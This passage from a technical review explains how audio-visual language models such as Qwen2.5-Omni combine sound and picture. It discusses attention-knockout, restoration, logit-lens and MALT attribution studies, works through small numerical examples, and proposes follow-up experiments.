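Information from the clip reached the correct letter both directly from the audio and video tokens and through the wording of the question. For questions about speech attributes, it took only the direct route. Kim and colleagues had found similar variation in video models. For questions about which way an object moved or how many objects there were, video information passed through the question's wording before reaching the correct option. For action recognition, most of it went directly to the option.

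Part of this effect may be unrelated to the clip. To answer "B", the last token needs the label of the right option, and the obvious source is the token for that letter. Blocking that route could lower the probability of "B" even if the model had already identified the right option elsewhere. To separate the two effects, one could instead replace the letter token's state with its state from a run with the same options but a different clip. If the model still answered "B", the last token would need the letter token only for its label.

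### Separate images and sounds

A prompt can also contain several unrelated images and recordings with text between them. Suharitdamrong and colleagues studied such prompts with AV-Odyssey, a benchmark in which the model might hear one instrument and have to choose the matching picture from four. In other questions, it sees one picture and chooses from four recordings. The item to match is the reference, and the four choices are the candidates. The most common order, used in 1,001 of the 1,304 selected prompts, is:

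system prompt, C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄, question, reference, O₁, O₂, O₃, O₄

Two routes lead to the answer. In the first, information moves from the candidates' tokens and the question to the reference in the middle layers, then to the last token in the late layers. In the second, it moves from the candidates' tokens to the option letters, then to the last token. Blocking the last token's direct attention to the candidates or the question had a negligible effect.

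The correct option's letter received information mainly from the correct candidate, and less from the wrong candidates and the reference. In the late layers, the last token also received information from the letters of the wrong options. Blocking these routes made the right answer more likely, so the wrong options compete with it. This competition did not appear in the questions about a single video.

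The reference and the candidates are always in different modalities, so the route through the reference involves cross-modal transfer in the strict sense. When the reference is a recording, its audio tokens receive information from the pictures, and the answer depends on that information. In the video questions, however, most information from the clip passed from each modality into text.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues point out that in both settings information collects in tokens late in the sequence. They attribute this to the causal mask, because late tokens have the most to read from. Placing the reference before the candidates would test this explanation. The reference could then no longer read from the candidates, so some later part of the prompt would have to collect the information instead.

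The evidence for these routes is narrower than for the video route, since it comes from the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, with no replication in video-SALMONN2+.

### Discarding tokens on the way

If the question tokens have received the information they need from the clip by a certain layer, the model should be able to answer without the clip's tokens after that layer. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested this in the 3-billion-parameter model by deleting the audio and video tokens after layer 26 and the tokens for the question's wording after layer 29. They kept the tokens for the answer options.

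| Tokens discarded | Speech recognition | Visual recognition | Visual counting | WorldSense, all tasks | Prefill time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.25% | 46.58% | 43.90% | 45.75% | 2,289 ms |
| Question wording | 50.25% | 46.83% | 44.39% | 46.13% | 2,280 ms |
| Audio | 50.25% | 47.55% | 44.39% | 45.94% | 2,232 ms |
| Video | 50.75% | 46.10% | 43.90% | 45.85% | 2,099 ms |
| All three | 49.75% | 46.59% | 42.93% | 46.23% | 2,089 ms |

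With everything discarded, speech recognition accuracy fell by half a percentage point, or one question out of 201. On WorldSense, the model answered a net five more questions correctly out of 1,047, and no task type changed by more than two questions. Accuracy on a speech-counting task also held steady, but it was barely above chance to begin with, at 26 per cent, so it could not have fallen much.

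Discarding tokens saves just under 9 per cent of the time, nearly all of it from the video tokens. The saving is limited because the model still processes every token in the first 26 of its 36 layers. For prompts with separate images and sounds, discarding the candidates, question wording and reference at different layers saved about 5 per cent.

The earlier masking test showed that the model didn't need the clip from layer 31 onwards, and this result shows that it doesn't need the clip after layer 26. The result doesn't identify the route, because deleting the clip after layer 26 would have just as little effect if the last token had read the clip directly in layer 20.

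### When a block changes little

Suppose a token gives two earlier tokens a weight of 0.5 each and a third a weight of 0. The first two have the value 1 and the third has the value 0, so the output is 1. Blocking one of the first two moves its weight to the other and leaves the output at 1, so neither token seems to matter when each is tested alone. The output falls to 0 only when both are blocked.

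Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* and call the effect attention self-repair. They compare it to a firing squad of two soldiers, where stopping either one alone wouldn't save the prisoner. They found such cases in every input to the text models they tested, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes further kinds of compensation in text models, including backup attention heads that become active when researchers disable the usual ones.

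Neighbouring video frames often look alike, so video contains many near-duplicates. Blocking all the video tokens at once removes this redundancy, but not the redundancy between routes. If both the barking and the picture identify a dog, blocking either modality's edges to the question may have little effect. A small effect from blocking audio alone could therefore mean that the model didn't use the sound, or that the picture supplied the same information. If the joint knockout of audio and video has a much larger effect than the two separate effects added together, each modality was making up for the loss of the other.

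Blocking attention in one window of layers at a time has the same weakness. If the last token could read the clip directly in either layer 10 or layer 25, blocking one of them would have little effect because the other would still be available. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in their video models by blocking the direct edges in every layer. Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked the direct edges from audio and video only within windows, so their evidence against a direct route is good but less complete.

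Large effects also need careful interpretation. In the three-token example, v2 divides its attention between v1, a1 and itself in the proportions 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Blocking a1 shifts its weight to the other two, so the proportions become 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the attention output changes from (0.4, 0.6) to (1, 0). This removes the sound content, as intended, but also raises the picture content from 0.4 to 1. If the answer becomes less likely, either change could be responsible.

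One can instead keep the original weights and set the value of a1 to zero for this one edge. The output would then be (0.4, 0), with the sound removed and the picture content unchanged. This shortens the output vector, which can cause other problems, but if both kinds of block gave the same result, redistribution would be an unlikely explanation.

Experiments restricted to correct answers also reveal little about why a model makes mistakes. *Back to the Question* (2026) uses the same tool to study errors. It takes questions that the model gets wrong when irrelevant images are added, blocks edges from those images in the middle layers, and counts how many answers become correct.

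### Answers without options

When a question is multiple-choice, the model can collect evidence in the answer options. Kim and colleagues removed the options and had the model complete a sentence such as "The gray cube moves to the". The last token then drew information directly from the video as well as through the question. In longer answers, it also drew on the verbs the model had already produced. With each new verb, the last token relied more on the answer so far and less on information taken directly from the video or the question.

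For audio, too, the route depends on the task. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blocked attention in windows of five layers in four models that take in audio and text, including Qwen3-Omni. For multiple-choice questions about a recording, the routes from audio to prompt and from prompt to answer generally mattered more than the direct route from audio to answer. When the models transcribed speech, blocking the generated words' direct attention to the audio usually did the most damage. This makes sense, since a transcript needs every word in order and a short instruction has few tokens to store them in.

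*AudioLens* (2025) had models complete sentences about attributes such as a speaker's gender. In the final layers, the last token usually held more information about the attribute than the word naming that attribute did, which suggests the models didn't rely on the preceding text alone.

Good evidence supports the route through the question for multiple-choice answers in the models tested. The same route may not apply to captions, where the model has no answer options and can attend to the clip again as it generates each word.

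### Present but not needed

Restoration and knockout can give different results for the same tokens and both be correct. Suppose that after the first layer of the three-token example, a question token gives a1 and v2 a weight of 0.5 each. Their states are (0.4, 1.6) and (1.4, 0.6), so the question token receives 0.8 of sound from a1 and 0.3 from v2. Suppose also that the probability of the answer "siren" rises with the amount of sound received until that amount reaches 0.8, then stays level.

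| Run | Sound held by v2 | Sound reaching the question token | Probability of "siren" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.6 | 1.1 | High |
| v2 blocked from reading a1 | 0 | 0.8 | High |
| Soundtrack silenced | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Soundtrack silenced, v2 restored | 0.6 | 0.3 | In between |

The copy in v2 is usable, but the intact model can manage without it because the question token gets enough from a1.

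Information can also be present in a form that the model fails to use. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues joined two recordings end to end and asked models which sounds occurred and in what order. One model, Audio-Flamingo-Next, recognised the genre of a single piece of music 94 per cent of the time, but correctly answered only 35 per cent of the questions about joined pieces. Yet a simple classifier trained on the states of the prompt tokens identified the genre of each piece with 90 per cent accuracy. The classifier was trained specifically for this task, and the model may have no mechanism that uses the same pattern.

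The two methods rank the directions differently for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. In Jung and colleagues' restoration experiments, sound information in video tokens had the larger effect. In the knockout experiments, blocking audio tokens from attending to video had the larger effect. This may be because the experiments used different clips and questions, or because video tokens far outnumber audio tokens, so restoring all of them restores more states. The difference could also reflect what the information copied in each direction is useful for.

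A model can recognise a cough when the question tokens attend directly to the audio tokens, and a second copy of the sound in the video tokens adds little. To report what a man said just before he put on a jacket, the model has to connect certain words with a certain moment in the video. An audio token that has already attended to the frames around it combines the two. If the question tokens had to collect the words and the jacket separately, they would also have to match the words to the right moment. That would explain why blocking the exchange between audio and video tokens hurts speech recognition and speaker detection most, although the knockouts don't test this explanation directly.

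## Captioning with mismatched sound, and the dispute over depth

Selvakumar and colleagues studied captions instead of multiple-choice answers. They tested mainly the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on 500 clips, half of which had a soundtrack from another video. For the mismatched clips, the model often described sounds that suited the picture, although its audio tokens contained information about the actual sounds. The team located the problem in the late layers, where they also think sound and picture combine. The question-answering experiments point to the middle layers instead.

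### Making and scoring the clips

The clips come from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with five human-written descriptions of each soundtrack. GPT-4.1 described the pictures, and the researchers corrected its descriptions where needed. To create mismatches, they turned the descriptions into vectors, paired pictures with soundtracks to make the descriptions as dissimilar as possible, and kept the 250 least similar pairs. In one, a black bird sits on a wire with its beak open while a man talks, water runs and something taps. The other 250 clips kept their own soundtracks.

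Existing tests create too little conflict between sound and picture for this purpose. AVHBench includes questions whose pictures should mislead a model about the sound, but Selvakumar and colleagues found that accuracy was higher with the picture (75.6 per cent) than without it (73.0 per cent).

The model wrote its captions in response to the prompt "describe what you see and hear". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compared each caption with the reference descriptions and scored sound and picture separately from 0 to 1. It lowered the score for missing sounds and for invented ones. One example in its instructions gives 0.25 to a caption that mentions a drill, misses the music and the speech, and adds birdsong, rustling and a sigh.

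Two graduate students scored 200 of the captions by the same rules. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for picture. Like the judge, the students saw only the texts, not the clips, so their agreement shows that the judge compares texts much as people do, but not that the reference descriptions are complete. If a reference omits a faint sound, a caption that mentions it loses marks.

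Captions scored 60 per cent for sound on clips with their own soundtrack and 23 per cent on mismatched clips. (That is a relative drop of 62 per cent, although the paper gives 56 per cent as the largest drop for any model.)

One clip shows a helicopter over a city, paired with the sound of a baby crying and a child speaking. The model mentioned the child, but it also described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct". Mismatched soundtracks are unnatural, and assuming that a visible helicopter can be heard is usually sensible, but the model doesn't present such assumptions as guesses.

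### Reading words from the audio tokens

The low scores could mean that the language model never recognised the sounds. To check, Selvakumar and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020. Normally, a model applies its unembedding matrix W only to the final state at the position where it predicts the next word. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state h of any token i after any layer l:

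logits = W hᵢ(l)

The word with the highest logit is the one that the model would predict if the network stopped there.

In the three-token example, suppose the vocabulary has only two words, and that the first number of a state becomes the logit for "car" and the second the logit for "siren" when W is applied. After the first layer, a1 has the state (0.4, 1.6), so the lens gives "siren" a probability of 77 per cent. The state of v2 is (1.4, 0.6), so the lens gives "car" a probability of 69 per cent. Someone who records only the top word at each position would find the siren in a1 but miss it in v2, even though v2 also contains some of the sound.

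The researchers recorded the top word at every audio token. In Qwen2.5-Omni, meaningful words appeared mainly in the last five layers. Sources of sound, such as "drill" and "horse", appeared more consistently than actions such as "drilling" and "neighing". Some of the words were Chinese, which fits the model's large amount of Chinese training data. The judge then scored how many of the reference sounds these words covered. Selvakumar and colleagues repeated the measurement on two other models:

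| Model, mismatched clips | Reference sounds found by the logit lens | Caption score for sound |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) | 61.4% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9% | 34.1% |

The pictures don't show what made these sounds, so the words must reflect the soundtrack. The size of the gap is less certain, because the two columns measure different things. The lens score measures recall, whereas the caption score also falls with every invented sound. The lens also has many more chances to be right, since a ten-second clip has about 250 audio tokens and the last five layers alone give about 1,250 words. Scoring the same words against the description of an unrelated soundtrack would show how many matches occur by chance.

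The depth at which the words appear is weak evidence of when the model recognises a sound, because the logit lens detects information only in the form the model uses for output, and the last layers convert states into that form. A classifier trained on earlier layers might detect the same information there.

### Blocking the clip from the caption

To find out why the sounds don't reach the caption, Selvakumar and colleagues used attention knockout. They blocked the generated words from attending to either the video tokens or the audio tokens in nine neighbouring layers, then moved this window through the network. The prompts asked for one modality at a time, either "describe what you see" or "describe what you hear". The changes in this table are approximate and relative to the score without a block:

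| Clips | Description of | Audio blocked | Video blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own soundtrack | Picture | No clear change | Falls 10% from layer 15 onwards |
| Own soundtrack | Sound | Falls 10% | Falls 10% |
| Mismatched | Picture | No clear change | Falls gradually from layer 15, by 40% in the final layers |
| Mismatched | Sound | Falls by up to 50% in the final layers | Rises 50% in the final layers |

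When sound and picture agree, blocking either has little effect, because the other supplies much of the same information. On mismatched clips, blocking the video in the late layers improved the description of the sound, so evidently the model could use the soundtrack but the video interfered.

It is less clear how far the description recovered. The paper reports a gain of about 50 per cent, with the result approaching the level of clips with their own soundtrack. But a 50 per cent increase on a score of 23 per cent would give only about 35 per cent, well short of the 60 per cent for those clips. If the block instead closed half the gap, the score would still be only about 42 per cent. The prompt "describe what you hear" may start from a higher score than the prompt for both modalities, which would explain some of the discrepancy.

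Selvakumar and colleagues found the same improvement in VideoLLaMA 2.1. In one clip, a dog chases a chicken while the soundtrack is someone typing. The model's ordinary caption listed barking as the main sound, but with video blocked the model described a keyboard. The published example also changes the prompt from "describe what you see and hear" to "describe what you hear", so it doesn't isolate the effect of the block.

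The improvement on mismatched clips was smaller in MiniCPM-o 2.6. The researchers suggest that this model takes in information from the clip over more than nine layers, so no single window blocks all of it. Blocking video also improved the model's descriptions of sound on clips with their own soundtrack. In one such clip, a hand picks up an object wrapped in plastic while a man speaks off-screen. The model mentioned only crinkling plastic until video was blocked, then also mentioned the man.

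### The vision-only model's choice of words

Developers build many audio-visual models by adding audio to a model already trained on text and images. Selvakumar and colleagues suspected that the preference for the picture comes from this earlier training. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the sound in a video. At each word of its answer, they gave Qwen2.5-VL, a related model without audio, the same video, prompt and answer so far, and compared the two models' probabilities for the next word.

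One measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities P and Q:

KL = Σ P(word) × log(P(word) / Q(word))

The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical, and it averaged 0.4. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.4 means that if one model is certain of the next word, the other gives that word a probability of 67 per cent.

The other measure was the rank that the vision-only model gave to each word Qwen2.5-Omni had chosen. Among words about sound, 66.06 per cent were the vision-only model's first choice, 19.30 per cent its second or third, and 14.63 per cent ranked lower. In the helicopter clip, the words about the helicopter's sound were first choices, but "child speaking" was not.

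Selvakumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in InternOmni, whose developers started from the weights of the vision-language model InternVL. The divergence was 0.46, and 70.62 per cent of the words about sound were InternVL's top prediction.

The researchers suggest that the bias comes from the starting weights or from later training on mostly visual examples. They recommend balancing the training data better, or training on mismatched clips so that the model is penalised for guessing from the picture.

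The comparison is consistent with this account but doesn't test it. Half the clips had their own soundtrack, and a vision-only model should often predict the sound of those clips correctly. The vision-only model also received the answer so far, which makes many words easy to predict. After "the sound of a helicopter flying over a", both models will probably predict "city", whatever the soundtrack.

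On mismatched clips, a vision-only model will naturally agree with any answer that describes the picture, whatever caused the bias. The agreement therefore shows little more than that the answer ignored the sound. To test the suggested cause, researchers would have to train the same model on different mixtures of data and compare the results.

### Crowded out or never transferred

The knockouts show that the video interferes when the model generates a description. They don't show whether audio information had reached the video tokens.

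In the three-token example, suppose a caption token gives a1 a weight of 0.2 and v2 a weight of 0.8. The state of v2 is (1.4, 0.6) if it includes some information about the siren, and (2, 0) if v2 could not attend to a1.

| State of v2 | Caption token receives | With v2 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.6), some sound transferred | (1.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 1.6) |
| (2, 0), no sound transferred | (1.68, 0.32) | (0.4, 1.6) |

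Whether transfer succeeds or doesn't happen at all, picture content is larger than sound content before the block and smaller after it. A better description of the sound is therefore consistent with either case. It shows that visual content crowds out the sound at read-out, when a generated word takes in information from the clip.

Researchers could test whether the transfer also fails by repeating the restoration experiment on mismatched clips. They would silence the swapped soundtrack, restore the video tokens' states from the run with sound, and check whether the model becomes more likely to name the right sound. Suharitdamrong and colleagues name mismatched clips as a natural next step for their method.

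The model's answer sometimes follows the sound instead of the picture, as it did in the audio-dominant clips that Jung and colleagues selected. Cascone and colleagues found that when models do mention a swapped-in sound, they rely mainly on audio positions to produce the words for it.

### Four measurements of depth

Besides the two knockout studies, two restoration studies measured depth, one of them on models that take in sound and text only:

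| Study | Model | Output | Intervention | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selvakumar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, 36 layers | Caption | Block generated words from the clip, nine layers at a time | From layer 15, largest in the final layers |
| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, 36 layers | Option letter | Block the question from the clip, seven layers at a time | Middle layers |
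| Jung and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, 28 layers | Option letter | Restore all video tokens, ten layers at a time | Largest in the middle layers |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio | One word | Restore all text tokens, one layer at a time | Near zero at first, rising sharply from about layer 18 |

Chen and colleagues asked about the animal in a recording, or about the speaker's emotion, gender or language. After silencing the recording, they restored the text tokens' states one layer at a time. Those states contain whatever the text tokens have taken in from the recording by that layer, so the curve shows how much of the needed information has arrived. (Recovery is always complete at the last layer, so what matters is where the curve rises.)

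The recovery curve differed between model families. In DeSTA2 and DeSTA2.5, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. Voxtral peaked earlier than the other models for emotion and gender. No single depth can therefore apply to all models, and the strongest comparison is between the two studies of Qwen2.5-Omni.

The "late" and "middle" layers are also closer together than they sound. If layer 31 is the last of 32 in the Qwen audio models, the rise that Chen and colleagues call late begins just past the halfway point, or at about layer 20 in a 36-layer model. In the question-answering experiments, Suharitdamrong and colleagues could delete the clip after layer 26 without lowering accuracy. Both findings would make sense if the text tokens took in most of the sound between about layers 20 and 26.

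To produce their curve, Jung and colleagues restored video tokens in the audio-dominant clips. This helps only if the video tokens had already taken in the sound in the intact run and later tokens have yet to use it. Early windows can fail the first condition and late windows the second. The peak in the middle therefore shows roughly when the video tokens have the information and other tokens have yet to use it, rather than when the information moves from audio to video. The ten-layer window covers more than a third of the network, so it can't locate this point precisely.

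The low effect in late windows supports the question-answering study, since by then the answer no longer depends much on the sound information in the video tokens. But this experiment also used multiple-choice questions, so it can't settle what happens in captions.

### Tasks, target tokens and window widths

Differences between the tasks are the most promising explanation. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang and colleagues found that the same audio-text models used a more direct route for transcription than for multiple-choice questions. On the questions, the prompt's tokens generally took in audio information in earlier layers and passed it on in later ones.

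Joining two recordings end to end sharply lowered three of the four models' accuracy in answering questions, but it raised the word error rate in transcription by only 0.10 to 1.30 percentage points.

Captioning resembles transcription in that the answer is long and a prompt such as "describe what you hear" has few tokens in which to collect details. Direct attention to the clip would therefore be useful throughout the answer. This doesn't explain why that attention should occur in late layers, and in transcription the layer with the largest effect varied between models.

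The two studies of Qwen2.5-Omni also blocked different tokens. Selvakumar and colleagues blocked only the generated words, so the prompt's tokens could still take in information from the clip at every layer, and the team would have missed a transfer into the prompt in the middle layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues looked for that transfer, but their model answered with a single letter, so they couldn't see how later words use the clip. One team writes that integration happens late and the other that it happens in the middle, but they may be describing different steps.

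Window width explains much less. A nine-layer window centred on layer 18 covers layers 14 to 22, and one centred on layer 31 covers layers 27 to 35. These windows don't overlap, so width alone can't move an effect from the middle layers to the final ones. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues tried nine-layer windows on their own questions, the drops were still well localised, though the recovery after them was harder to see.

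The two studies tested almost the same late layers and got opposite results. In one study, deleting the clip after layer 26 left layers 27 to 35 without it, but multiple-choice accuracy held steady. In the other, blocking the clip from generated words in the final layers changed the descriptions of mismatched clips by 40 to 50 per cent. The second result is good evidence that captions depend on something in the late layers that multiple-choice answers don't need.

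The middle layers are harder to judge from the captioning results, because a generated word that can't attend to the clip in those layers may still get the same information in later ones.

### Whether sinks explain the late effect

Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the apparent late integration in captions may reflect attention to sinks, but they acknowledge that captions and multiple-choice answers may use different routes in the late layers. In the same model, the video sinks appear at layer 31, and masking the video from that layer onwards did not change multiple-choice accuracy.

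That is a good reason to distrust the attention maps, but the captioning study also blocked attention, which made descriptions of the picture 40 per cent worse. This shouldn't have happened if the sinks contain nothing useful and removing them does no harm.

Removing sinks might instead disrupt the model in general. That disruption could spoil a caption while leaving a single-letter answer unchanged, because each word of a caption affects the words after it. But general disruption should also make descriptions of the sound worse, and they improved.

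A third possibility is that blocking the sinks frees attention for the audio tokens. Suppose a caption token gives 0.7 of its attention to a sink with a value of zero, 0.2 to v2 and 0.1 to a1:

| Blocked | Weight on v2 | Weight on a1 | Caption token receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.32, 0.28) |
| Sink only | 0.67 | 0.33 | (1.07, 0.93) |
| Sink and v2 | 0 | 1 | (0.4, 1.6) |

Blocking an empty sink more than triples both the audio and the video content but leaves their ratio unchanged. Audio content exceeds video content only when v2 is also blocked, so in this example the ordinary video token causes the interference. But a real model has many attention heads, and some may attend only to video sinks and audio tokens. In those heads, blocking the sinks would strengthen only the audio content.

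Two other results are hard to reconcile with the sink explanation. Blocking video starts to affect descriptions of the picture at about layer 15, long before these sinks appear. Blocking the audio tokens in the final layers cut the score for sound by up to half, but the sinks that Suharitdamrong and colleagues describe at layer 31 are among the video tokens. On their account, something else must explain why late access to the audio matters so much for captions.

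The late-integration account has gaps too. In the captioning study's attention maps, the share of attention going to audio falls to nearly zero after the first few layers, yet blocking what remains has a large effect. A few important heads could explain this, since averaging over all heads would hide them, but nobody has identified them. The study also can't establish that integration is mainly late without testing what information the prompt's tokens receive in earlier layers.

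A token classed as a sink isn't necessarily empty. Jung and colleagues found that restoring certain video sinks made answers that depended on sound more likely, though only by about 6 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model. Their definition of a sink was also much looser, so the result doesn't show that the few strong sinks at layer 31 contain useful information. But it does mean that researchers have to test whether those sinks are empty rather than assume they are.

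### A test on the same clips

A decisive experiment would use the same model, the same mismatched clips and the prompt "describe what you hear", and block different groups of video tokens from the generated words in layers 31 to 35. A run without any block would first identify the sinks by a strict test. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Video tokens blocked | If ordinary video tokens supply visual content late | If the effect comes from removing sinks |
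|---|---|---|
| All | Sound description improves | Sound description improves |
| Sinks only | Little change | Most of the improvement |
| All except sinks | Most of the improvement | Little change |
| As many ordinary tokens as there are sinks, from the same frames | Little change | Little change |

The prompt "describe what you see" would provide a second check, with descriptions getting worse where those of the sound get better.

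If blocking only the sinks produced most of the improvement, their content could still be the cause. Researchers could test this by replacing each sink's value with its average over many clips while leaving the attention weights alone. This would remove the sink's information about the particular clip without redistributing attention. If the description of the sound still improved, the sinks had been supplying visual content; otherwise, the improvement came from removing the sinks themselves.

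The existing sweep allows a check that takes less work. A nine-layer window centred on layer 26 covers layers 22 to 30, ending just before the sinks appear. If the description of the sound improves with this window, something other than the sinks must be the cause.

Researchers could test the role of the task by pairing the same mismatched clips with a multiple-choice question about which sound is playing. If blocking video in the late layers improved the caption but didn't change the multiple-choice answer, the difference between the studies would come from the task rather than the clips. Blocking the prompt's tokens from attending to the clip in the middle layers during captioning would then show how much the caption depends on the route found in the question-answering study.

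## Which tokens supply each generated word

Blocking a caption's access to the clip shows what the caption loses, but it also changes how the model distributes its remaining attention. Cascone and colleagues instead analyse an unmodified run. Their method, MALT (Multimodal Attribution via Logit Tracing), splits the logit of a generated word into the amounts contributed by different positions. In one of their clips, a man is visible while a baby cries off screen. Video positions contributed more to the logit than audio positions when Qwen2.5-Omni 3B wrote "man", while audio positions contributed more when it wrote "baby".

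### Splitting a logit

The main equation is a sum:

logit = C(V) + C(A) + C(Q) + C(G) + C(K) + E + ε

The first four terms are the amounts read from video positions, audio positions, the prompt and the words generated so far. C(K) combines the amounts from positions before the clip and from fixed bias vectors in the attention blocks. E comes directly from the input at the position where the model predicts the word, and ε is rounding error. Any term can be negative, which means it made the word less likely.

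MALT finds these amounts by working backwards from the position that predicts the word:

1. The logit is the dot product of the final hidden state with a vector for that word, called the readout direction. MALT treats the divisor in the model's final normalisation as a constant, so that step becomes a simple rescaling.
2. In each layer, starting from the top, MALT converts the readout direction into one that applies to the input of the feed-forward block.
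3. It then holds the attention weights fixed. The attention output is now a plain weighted sum of values, so each position's contribution is its weight times the dot product of its value with the readout direction, added up over heads.
4. The readout direction continues down the residual stream to the next layer, where the steps repeat. Whatever remains at the bottom is E.

Step 2 needs a convention because the feed-forward block in these models is gated, which means that it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose the first number is 3, with 2 from audio and 1 from video, and the second is 4, with 3 from audio and 1 from video. The product is 12. Audio alone accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 and video alone for 1 × 1 = 1. The other 5 comes from multiplying one source by the other, and MALT splits it evenly, giving 8.5 to audio and 3.5 to video. (A further factor, which depends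 on the first number, is also held constant.)

Over 74,771 generated tokens, the terms reproduced the logit with an average error of 0.041 logit units, or 0.11 per cent. This confirms the arithmetic but not how the shared 5 was divided, because any division would still total 12. Cascone and colleagues tried the whole range of divisions. For words about sound events in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the share from earlier text rose from 5 to 28 per cent between the two extremes, and the share of C(K) fell from 59 to 23 per cent. Video's share stayed larger than audio's in every model, so the comparison between the two modalities is much more reliable than the absolute shares.

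### Nine models and 300 clips

The clips came from LU-AVS, a collection of videos with labels for 78 classes of sound event. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption describing the scene and its sounds. The researchers picked out the words that matched a labelled event and sorted them into source words, which name what makes the sound, such as "baby" or "ambulance", and sound words, which name the event, such as "crying" or "siren".

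| Model | Source words: video | Source words: audio | Sound words: video | Sound words: audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 41% | 5% | 26% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 33% | 5% | 21% | 8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 23% | 3% | 15% | 5% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 25% | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 29% | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| Ola-7B | 22% | 8% | 14% | 10% |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 27% | 8% | 15% | 12% |
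| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 39% | 1% | 30% | 2% |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 39% | 0% | 29% | 1% |

(Ola-7B could process only 249 of the clips.)

In all nine models, video supplied more than audio for both kinds of word, but audio's share was larger, and video's smaller, for sound words than for source words. This difference remained when the researchers controlled for position by reweighting the sound words to match the positions of the source words, which tend to come earlier in a caption.

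Per token, the order of the modalities reverses in eight of the nine models. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a thousand audio tokens would supply 1.83 logit units to a sound word, compared with 0.51 for a thousand video tokens. The exception is VideoLLaMA2.1, which samples eight frames per clip, so its video total is divided among few tokens. These figures fit the earlier finding that each audio token receives more attention than each video token. However, a high contribution per token doesn't make a modality more important to the caption.

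Much of the logit comes from neither modality. C(K) accounts for 38 to 88 per cent of it in the six models that add a bias vector to every value, and 13 to 22 per cent in the other three. Because attention weights sum to one, the bias enters the output in full wherever the model attends, so it cannot be attributed to any particular position.

Shares of a raw logit can also mislead, because adding the same amount to every word's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A source that supports every word equally therefore gets a large share without influencing the choice. To correct for this, Cascone and colleagues also subtracted each source's contribution to the runner-up word from its contribution to the chosen word. For sound words in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the largest difference came from C(K) in 41 per cent of cases, from video in 26 per cent and from audio in 19 per cent. Audio was not the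 most frequent source of the largest difference in any model. However, the runner-up often means much the same as the chosen word. A sound that supports "crying" will also support "wailing", and the subtraction cancels the support they share.

### Words for swapped-in sounds

Clips whose sound and picture come from different events give a clearer test of MALT. Cascone and colleagues took 25 pairs of ten-second clips, such as a crying baby and a motorcycle, and swapped the soundtracks within each pair to get 50 mismatched clips. If MALT works, words for the event in the soundtrack should draw on audio positions.

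| Model | Words for the heard event | Average from video | Average from audio | Captions that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 43 | 0.00 | 5.90 | 28 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 35 | 0.09 | 5.04 | 26 of 50 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 26 | −0.49 | 7.65 | 16 of 50 |
| Ola-7B | 39 | −0.04 | 4.46 | 27 of 46 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 42 | −0.17 | 5.94 | 30 of 48 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 20 | 10.40 | 16.94 | 14 of 50 |

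They do in all six models that produced enough such words to interpret. The other three produced only two or three each. Words for the event in the picture drew mainly on video in all nine models. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, for instance, they got 8.32 units from video and 0.19 from audio.

This is good evidence that the scores follow the relevant modality, but it covers only words that the models wrote. Selvakumar and colleagues found that captions of mismatched clips often leave out the real sound, so MALT has no word for that sound to trace in those cases.

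### Removing the sound or the picture

Cascone and colleagues also replaced the sound with silence or the video with black frames, kept the caption's wording fixed and ran MALT again. These are the changes for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, in logit units:

| Words | Removed | Video | Audio | Earlier text | Whole logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source words | Sound | +0.69 | −0.66 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Sound words | Sound | +0.55 | −1.19 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
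| Source words | Picture | −7.02 | +3.17 | +1.36 | −3.30 |
| Sound words | Picture | −3.99 | +1.83 | +1.11 | −1.94 |

In the first row, the logit barely moves because a rise in video's contribution offsets a fall in audio's. An ordinary removal test would wrongly suggest that source words don't use the sound. Silencing the sound raised video's contribution in six of the nine models. Removing the picture raised audio's contribution in all nine, except for sound words in Audio-Visual Flamingo, where it hardly changed.

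The contribution of earlier text rose in every model under both tests. Each model wrote that text with access to the full clip, so a caption that already contains "a baby is" still gives evidence of the baby after the sound is removed.

Researchers had seen similar compensation in text models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer can increase another layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same in many later layers of several models, but describes the process as imperfect and noisy.

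It is tempting to think of compensation as a backup that switches on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the compensating components were working all along, pushing against the signal that the researchers removed. It describes a component's contribution as a straight line:

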